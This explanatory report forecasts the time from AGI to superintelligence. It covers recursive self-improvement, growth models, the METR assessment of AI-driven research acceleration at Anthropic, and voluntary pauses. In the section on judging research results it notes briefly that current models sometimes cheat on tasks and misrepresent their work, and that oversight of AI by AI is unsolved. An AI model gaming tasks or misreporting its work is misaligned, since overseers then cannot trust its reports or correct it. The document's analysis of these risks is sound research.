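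Even a model that perfectly imitated human writing could exceed any individual, because it could combine what thousands of authors know. Training on human writing therefore need not limit a model to human level. Trial-and-error training further weakens the case for such a limit, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have given them.

A narrower version of the argument, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, is harder to answer. This hypothesis, from their co-author Alexander Lerchner, holds that AI can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones, because forming them requires someone who experiences the physical world and turns it into symbols. AI's superhuman results would then come from speed and memory.

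Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They doubt that it could develop general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has suggested a similar test, in which an AI has to discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

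These thought experiments show what researchers expect rather than anything an AI has done. They also set a very high standard, since almost nobody alive before Newton could have worked out general relativity, and people needed centuries of collective work to reach it. An AI that failed might still match all but a few human minds.

If the barrier is real, it limits how capable a single AI can become much more than it limits what many AIs can do together. Genewein and colleagues think a large enough group of AIs could still become superintelligent by working with human concepts faster and on a greater scale.

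### The mathematical results of 2026

The strongest evidence against a cap comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he produced with Claude, ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed the next day that it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

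Claude could not have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had published one in 167 years. That rules out the simple version of the cap, at least in mathematics. However, people may have been close to a proof themselves. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft of a different proof without AI, which other mathematicians are still working through.

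The proof was also partly human work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler case he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. He admitted he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument. Three days later, Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, the conjecture that some easily defined calculations have no efficient method. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal Claude model discovered that proof.

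Mathematicians disagree about how many new ideas AI has produced. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argued that AI's advances were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said his company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics. In October, OpenAI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said the proof used many ideas people had toyed with but never put together.

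Other results look more original. In spring 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians had followed Erdős in treating it as a question about probability. ChatGPT took a different approach and found a proof less than a page long, according to Physics World. Nature (2026) reports that the strategy surprised specialists.

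Within a week of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Because other people could use the idea on a new problem, it was more than a lucky find. In August, James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that a problem about prime numbers had needed a real new idea, and that a paper by Claude seemed to provide it.

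Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. It infers this from several November results that share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers). But mathematicians already studied tensor geometry, so the framework may be a new use of an old tool.

The Riemann proof does not yet settle the matter. Keating thought at first glance that its ingredients were completely different from those of OpenAI's October proof. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was new theory and how much was existing techniques. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics as far as anyone can tell, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's enormous search for chess moves.

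The answer should become clearer as people rework the proof. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines within five days. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation for human readers but leaves one necessary estimate unproved.

If the proof contains only familiar concepts, the abstraction barrier will remain but matter less. In March, Terence Tao said that mathematicians were fairly sure the problem required either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. An AI that can find such connections could go well beyond human achievements before it needs to form a concept of its own. The better mind and the workforce are also harder to tell apart here, because a very large search can produce an idea that looks like the result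 of exceptional insight.

It is less clear whether AI can do the same outside mathematics, where it usually has no proof checker to learn from. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The mathematician writing for CNA cites compressed sensing, a method for producing MRI images from far fewer measurements. Its inventors first had to ask the right question, and he believes current models would not have known how to do that.

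In the physical sciences, an AI also has to test its ideas with experiments. Genewein and colleagues think the speed of those experiments could limit progress for a single brilliant mind as well as for a large workforce.

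## Whether AI that does AI research shortens the interval

Cheaper computing and extra copies would make AI more capable even if people still did all the research. If AI takes over the research, each improvement can also speed up the next, a process called recursive improvement. People have argued since the 1960s that this would make the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence short.

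### The argument from Good to Chalmers

I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected the resulting "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI now openly plan to use their current models to develop their next ones.

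Good's machine is superintelligent from the start. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers began lower, with AI at the human level. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. People will build AI that is at least as intelligent as a human.
2. They will build it with a method that they can improve, so AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. The more intelligent a system is, the better it is at designing intelligent systems.
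4. AI above the human level will therefore design a better AI than people could, which will design a better one still.
5. Nothing will prevent these systems from using their abilities in this way.
6. Therefore, AI far beyond the human level will follow soon after AI at the human level.

Chalmers explains the second premise by comparing AI with having children. Parents produce human-level intelligence but can't refine the method to get ever cleverer children, whereas programmers can usually refine a program. Chalmers allowed "soon after" to mean decades for the step from human-level AI to AI that exceeds every human.

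The argument depends most on the third premise, that the gains do not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first AI designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, and that one designs another 2.5% better. If the gains keep halving, performance levels off about 21% above that of the first AI, so there is no explosion even though each system is better than its designer.

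### One skill is enough to start

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but the argument depends on only one of them, AI research. Human-level competence matters to the argument only because a system at that level is assumed to be able to do this research.

Chalmers's more careful version of the argument has two conditions. One ability must help to produce more of itself, and the other abilities that people care about must rise along with it. The second condition could fail for an AI with a jagged profile of abilities. The AI might become superb at making training cheaper without getting much better at managing people, and superintelligence that covers every task would then arrive later.

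In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI companies to automate AI research before most other work. AI research is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its rivals. In one early trial, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

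The process could therefore begin years before any system meets an all-tasks definition of AGI, while a minimal AGI in Legg's sense might not be able to begin it.

If AI starts speeding up research before strict AGI arrives, both AGI and ASI come sooner than if the speedup starts with AGI. Suppose strict AGI is four years away at today's pace and ASI is seven. If AI doubles the pace of research from year 2, AGI arrives in year 3 and ASI in year 4.5. If the doubling begins only when AGI arrives, the dates are year 4 and year 5.5. The interval is a year and a half in both cases. The early start would make it shorter only if research kept accelerating, because the pace would then already be higher when AGI arrived.

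### A growth equation

Economists describe the process with an equation that Chan and colleagues also use:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

*A* is the level of AI software, measured here by how much research a fixed set of chips can do. *E* is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β, which increases with effort and decreases with past progress.

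While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because better software lets the same chips do more research. The growth rate is then A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1.

In the table, the first doubling of *A* takes a year and λ is 1. In the fast case β is 2/3, so each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. In the slow case β is 4/3, and each doubling takes about 26% longer.

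| | Speeds up (*r* = 1.5) | Steady (*r* = 1) | Fades (*r* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Fourth doubling | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Seventh doubling | 3 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| Tenth doubling | 6 weeks | 1 year | 8 years |
| Time to grow 46-fold | 3.5 years | 5.5 years | 9.9 years |
| Time to grow 1,024-fold | 4.4 years | 10 years | 35 years |

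DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence requires as many hours of work in a year as 46,000 expert-level copies could do. Reaching that number from 1,000 copies would require a 46-fold increase, which takes about a decade even in the fading case. The time needed for a 1,000-fold increase depends much more on *r*, ranging from 4.4 years in the fast case to 35 in the slow one.

None of the three cases has a plateau. In the fading case AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the fast case the equation reaches infinity after 4.8 years, which no physical system can do. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and expect some kind of limit to bend any real curve into an S shape long before that point. They say nobody knows how far AI would get before such limits slowed it.

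### Ideas that get harder to find

The best evidence that β matters comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the trend known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity is falling in farming and medicine.

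The philosopher David Thorstad relies on this finding in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume sustained, very fast growth with little evidence. Besides the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, he cites bottlenecks and physical limits on chips and energy. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in rating.

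The chip figures weaken the case for an explosion less than they first appear to. Over about 43 years, chip researchers doubled density roughly 21 times, a two-million-fold improvement, with 18 times the effort. In the equation, those numbers give an *r* of about 5. If chips had done the research themselves, with research effort rising in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated even though new ideas were getting harder to find. Whether progress fades depends on how fast research effort grows compared with the difficulty, and human effort grew slowly because it takes decades to raise and train a researcher.

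For AI software, Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The same rise takes 4.4 years in the table's fast case. The difference is partly because software already improves faster than one doubling a year.

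These estimates are much less reliable than the figures for chips. They rest on limited data from a period when AI companies hired researchers and bought computing power at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration among the things economists have yet to estimate properly.

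Thorstad's point about chess depends on how progress is measured. Each fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by a constant factor, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. The useful measure for this argument is how much AI research a system can do, which we can't infer from chess ratings.

Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Superintelligence by DeepMind's definition might need only five or six doublings, so a brief acceleration could be enough to reach it, even if he is right that the acceleration would not last.

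### Two models that disagree

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a research loop, in which progress in one area helps research in others. For example, better software helps researchers design chips, and better chips help them improve software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

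In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, software research is fully automated, research in other areas is only 5% automated, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The model omits the limits that would eventually stop the acceleration, so the infinite result is a sign that the feedback is strong enough for growth to keep accelerating. According to the study, tasks AI can't yet do need not change this result if automation advances fast enough.

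Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that growth does not explode. In the model, AGI can do all the work that economic growth depends on, including science, and technology then advances at a rate set by the growth of computing power. That can sustain exponential growth even with a shrinking population.

The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a pace AI doesn't affect, and that the amount of computing needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI can improve its own technology, which creates a feedback loop. Restrepo's model is a good description of the world after that feedback has ended, but it can't show how advanced AI will be by then.

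### What fast researchers still wait for

An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person still has to wait for experiments, so the amount of computing those experiments need may determine whether AI research shortens the interval. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would then have to run fewer and fewer experiments. Small experiments may be enough, since researchers can already extrapolate from small models to much larger ones, but some ideas that work in a small model may fail in a large one.

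Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the fast case above, the seventh doubling also takes three months. If every doubling required a new three-month run, later doublings could not be faster, and growth would settle at 16-fold a year. This would add only about three months to the time needed for a 1,000-fold increase. Developers can also improve an existing model without repeating the whole run.

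Gains from chips take longer than gains from software, because companies need years to build factories and data centres. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 50% for AI that improves software, 65% for AI that also improves chip technology, and 80% for AI that expands chip production. The software loop could shorten the interval most, because developers can use better software almost at once, but by these estimates it is the least likely to sustain itself.

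In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year. The estimate depends partly on how close today's software is to the most efficient software possible, which nobody knows.

Fast researchers also need to know which of their results are improvements. This is easy when a new method trains the same model with half the computing power. It is much harder to judge a research plan that may produce useful results in two years, or an AI whose judgement is supposed to be better than its examiners'.

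Suppose AI researchers propose 100 changes, of which ten are real improvements, and a test accepts 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones. It accepts nine of each. If ideas become harder to find and only two changes in 100 are real improvements, the same test accepts about two good changes and ten bad ones. A larger workforce would propose more changes, but only a better test would increase the share of accepted changes that are good.

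AI systems could do the judging, but they may share the blind spots of the systems they judge. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight of AI by AI as an unsolved problem. Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure as models improve. Developers could instead release an AI and see how well its decisions turn out, but that might take months or years.

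The evaluation problem would mostly slow skills without a clear score, and under a strict definition of ASI those skills would set the date.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

AI already does a large share of the work inside AI companies. Anthropic provided little information about speed, but according to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

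Research output can grow by less than the amount of code produced. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that on standard economic assumptions each researcher's output more than doubled, as long as the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at progress more directly. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and saw test scores for unreleased models. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

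The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

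Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Research may also speed up less than coding does, because someone who writes code faster may still have to wait for the same experiment.

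Progress may also have sped up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new way of training can therefore speed up progress even when people do the research. METR thinks causes other than AI's help played a large part in the faster progress of late 2025. It also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that tests with easily checked answers may exaggerate the improvement.

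METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That reason is plausible, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics are worried because METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

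The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos came out and otherwise no change of pace. He also points out that the result surprised METR's staff, who had not expected much acceleration. This makes it less likely that they found what they were hoping to find.

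A step from AGI to ASI that would have taken six years at the old pace would take three at twice that pace. It would take less than three only if research kept accelerating. METR's estimate can't show whether it will, because a doubling of the pace today is compatible with every column of the table. Anthropic's researchers still direct most of the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, whereas *r* describes what happens once AI supplies the effort.

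METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in its current view. Chan and colleagues think that by September 2026 the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but were probably getting close.

### A pause that people choose

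The fifth premise of the argument is that nothing will stop AI from improving AI. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were a disaster or a decision by people or machines not to continue. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one.

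The delay will probably have little effect on when superintelligence arrives. The AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even if it were ten times as high, dangerous capabilities would arrive only about a month later.

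Waiting periods would do more, because they apply to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might go and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since these figures come from a model of how research might go, they are best for comparing policies.

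A much longer pause would need agreement between countries. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and that the United States is not far enough ahead of China to slow down alone for that long. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build superintelligence first. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments agreed to this and AI stayed near the human level for years, the plateau would not be evidence that AI had reached a technical limit.

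## Writing a forecast of the time from AGI to superintelligence

A forecast of the wait between AGI and superintelligence needs two dates, or one date and an interval, and the numbers are useful only if they refer to the same definitions. A forecaster can avoid most of the confusion in four steps:

1. Define AGI and ASI by comparison with the same people on the same tasks.
2. Say who will decide when a system has met each definition, and on what evidence.
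3. Give the interval as a range of probabilities.
4. Change the definition of AGI and check that the date of ASI stays the same.

### Defining and judging the end points

Suppose a forecaster compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals on 500 non-physical tasks. AGI could mean that on every task, judges who don't know who did the work rate the AI's version at least as highly as the professional's half the time. ASI could mean that they prefer the AI's version 95% of the time. On tasks that professionals already do perfectly, the judges could compare speed instead.

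The interval is then the time AI takes to go from matching these professionals to far exceeding them. If AGI meant matching a typical adult, the interval would also include the time AI takes to improve from that level to the professionals' level.

Forecasters have proposed different tests for whether AGI has arrived. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's two-part test. The AI must first pass every cognitive task that people typically can. Teams of people with full access to the system must then search for months without finding a weakness. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses several criteria for "general AI". One is that the system must pass for a human in a two-hour conversation with judges who ask difficult questions, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on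 another site.

The choice of test affects the dates. If Legg's search takes six months, the forecaster has to choose whether to date AGI from the start or the end of the search, and then date ASI the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only commercially available systems as AGI, but a company may use a new model internally for months before selling it. Someone who dated AGI by its release and ASI by its first internal use would underestimate the interval.

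The Institute also leaves the verdict to a majority of its panel of experts and forecasters, and a forecast of a vote can be hard to interpret. According to an update posted with *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected an earlier report on a different question, about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that the fastest scenario was the closest match, and the Institute had presented this share as a probability. The two can differ greatly. If everyone is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose a scenario, they all think it has no chance of winning a majority.

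### An invented forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, a 25% chance in 2031, and a 25% chance after 2035. The forecaster also thinks the interval from AGI to ASI has a 40% chance of being at most four years and a 60% chance of being at most seven. If the interval doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, the chance of ASI by 2035 is 40%.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Longest interval that gives ASI by 2035 | Chance of an interval that short | Chance of both |
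|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 7 years | 60% | 30% |
| 2031 | 25% | 4 years | 40% | 10% |
| After 2035 | 25% | None | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | | | **40%** |

Adding a typical interval to a typical AGI date can give a date for ASI that is too early. This forecaster sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and the middle of the range for the interval is about five and a half years, which suggests ASI in 2033. But under the forecaster's own numbers, the chance of ASI by 2035 is only 40%. The sum leaves out the 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2035, in which case ASI would also arrive after 2035, however short the interval.

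The interval may also depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI comes early because AI is already speeding up research, the same speed-up could shorten the interval. Suppose that after AGI in 2028, the interval has a 70% chance of being at most four years and a 90% chance of being at most seven, and that after a later AGI these chances are only 10% and 30%. The overall chances are still 40% and 60%, but the chance of ASI by 2035 rises to 47.5%. The increase is larger for nearer dates. For example, the chance that AGI arrives in 2028 and ASI follows by 2032 rises from 20% to 35%.

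Late AGI could instead make a short interval more likely, because computing gets cheaper every year and a company that built AGI late could run more copies of it from the start. If the forecaster swaps the two sets of chances to reflect this, the chance of ASI by 2035 falls to 32.5%. A forecaster should therefore give separate ranges of intervals for early and late AGI.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Some respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a certain year, and others gave the year by which the milestone would reach a certain probability. Forecasters can ask themselves both questions and see whether the answers agree.

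### Checking the forecast with a second definition

Suppose the forecaster adopts a stricter definition of AGI and expects a system to meet it exactly three years later in every case. The possible dates become 2031, 2034 and after 2038. The definition of ASI hasn't changed, so the interval from AGI to ASI must be three years shorter in each case, with a 40% chance of at most one year and a 60% chance of at most four. The chance of ASI by 2035 is still 40% (30% plus 10%).

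If the total had changed, the forecaster would have made a mistake. The most common mistake is to take the date of AGI from an easy definition and the interval from a strict one. In this example, combining AGI in 2028 or 2031 with the shorter intervals makes the chance of ASI reach 40% by 2032, three years too early, although each number is correct under its own definition.

An example of this mistake would be to combine Legg's 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 with I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and so expect superintelligence by 2029. Good's argument requires a machine that can design better machines, which a minimal AGI might not be able to do. Legg expects full AGI to take another three to six years after minimal AGI, and his scale places superintelligence beyond full AGI.

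Conversely, a forecast puts ASI too late if it takes the date of AGI from a strong definition and the interval to ASI from a weaker one. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) reports in a footnote that most machine-learning researchers thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 in one survey, or by 2060 in another. It then gives a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. The 30-year interval comes from earlier work by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it starts from AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person. The 2060 date is for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, so a reader who adds 30 years to it would count some of the same progress twice. The paper uses the figures only to show that researchers take superintelligence seriously, so mixing them doesn't weaken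 its argument.

### Published dates for AGI

Recent forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The sources include two Metaculus questions; Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which defines AGI and gives dates; and AI Impacts' latest survey, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date with a 50% chance |
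|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Legg, 2025 | Minimal AGI | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A "general" AI | November 2030 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
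| AI researchers, December 2024 | Full automation of every occupation | 2098 |

Legg's and Astral Codex Ten's forecasts may be consistent, even though their dates are six years apart. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's schedule puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034. An AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would be well beyond a typical person but wouldn't need to match Einstein, so it should arrive between minimal and full AGI on Legg's schedule. Astral Codex Ten's date of 2034 is at the late end of that range.

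Legg and the expert panel disagree about more than definitions. A full AGI should be able to outperform the professionals in the panel's definition, and the only other condition is that it cost no more than five times as much as human labour. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's schedule reaches full AGI by 2034 at the latest, 16 years before the panel's date. Falling computing costs make it unlikely that the cost limit explains much of that gap.

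The panel's forecast is also later than its middle date of 2050 suggests, because that date assumes AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts were also very uncertain about the date. If AGI does arrive this century, they gave a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. The panel's superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave the same 80% and a middle date of 2047.

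In AI Impacts' survey, as in earlier ones, researchers puzzlingly expect full automation of occupations much later than machines that can do every task, though the gap has fallen from 69 years in 2023 to 56. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580 researchers and thinks people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it recruited from. The answers were also 21 months old when the survey came out in September 2026.

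Even one person's forecasts can refer to different events. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the organisation. His median moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 in November 2020. The first date is an estimate based on his forecast for high-level machine intelligence, and the second is for a "point of no return", so some of the twenty-year drop may come from the difference between the two events.

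### Published forecasts of the interval

Fewer people have forecast the time from AGI to superintelligence. The Müller and Bostrom survey, which put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years of AGI and 75% within thirty, is more than a decade old.

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked Metaculus users how long after a weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive. By October 2025, 332 people had answered, with a combined median of 32.6 months. The median is much less informative without the range. In July 2025, when the median was 29.9 months, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of less than about eight months, a 25% chance of more than ten years, and a 12% chance of more than fifty years.

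Adding 32.6 months to the Metaculus date for weakly general AI gives May 2030 for superintelligence, six months before the platform's date for general AI. Adding it to the date for general AI gives July 2033. The 32.6 months are counted from weakly general AI, so 2030 is the better reading, but it is rough, because the sum of two medians is not generally the median of the total, and different people answered the questions at different times.

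A survey that asks about AGI and ASI separately can't show how long people expect the interval between them to be. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. About 22% said that AGI, meaning AI at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed, and about 6% said that ASI did.

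Suppose half the respondents to a survey expect AGI in 2027 and half in 2030, while half expect ASI in 2032 and half in 2040. If the people who expect AGI early also expect ASI early, the intervals between AGI and ASI are five and ten years. If the people who expect AGI early expect ASI late, the intervals are thirteen and two years. Researchers have to link each person's two answers to find out which is true.

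### Narrower milestones in place of AGI

The AI Futures Project divides the route to superintelligence into more specific milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

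The next milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The organisation's forecasters call this "AGI" in some of their charts. AGI in this sense is close to what other people call superintelligence, so the interval from TED-AI to ASI should be shorter than one that starts with minimal AGI.

These milestones focus on the skills that could speed up AI research. A forecaster can estimate each step separately and notice an early error before superintelligence arrives. But no company is likely to face the choice between firing its engineers and giving up AI, so somebody will have to judge which one a company would prefer.

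The forecasters prefer to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive by estimating how much AI speeds up coding. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI made software engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unassisted speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Anthropic's employee surveys suggest a doubling time of three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that the employees probably overestimate their speed-up.

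Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the researcher milestone only a 50% chance before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's investigation at Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model implied less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

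If a model gave such a low probability to what happened next, its ranges were probably too narrow, although METR's estimate could also be too high. Lifland and colleagues tried several simple methods, most of which point to 2027. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because some of the methods use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's own figures. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence.

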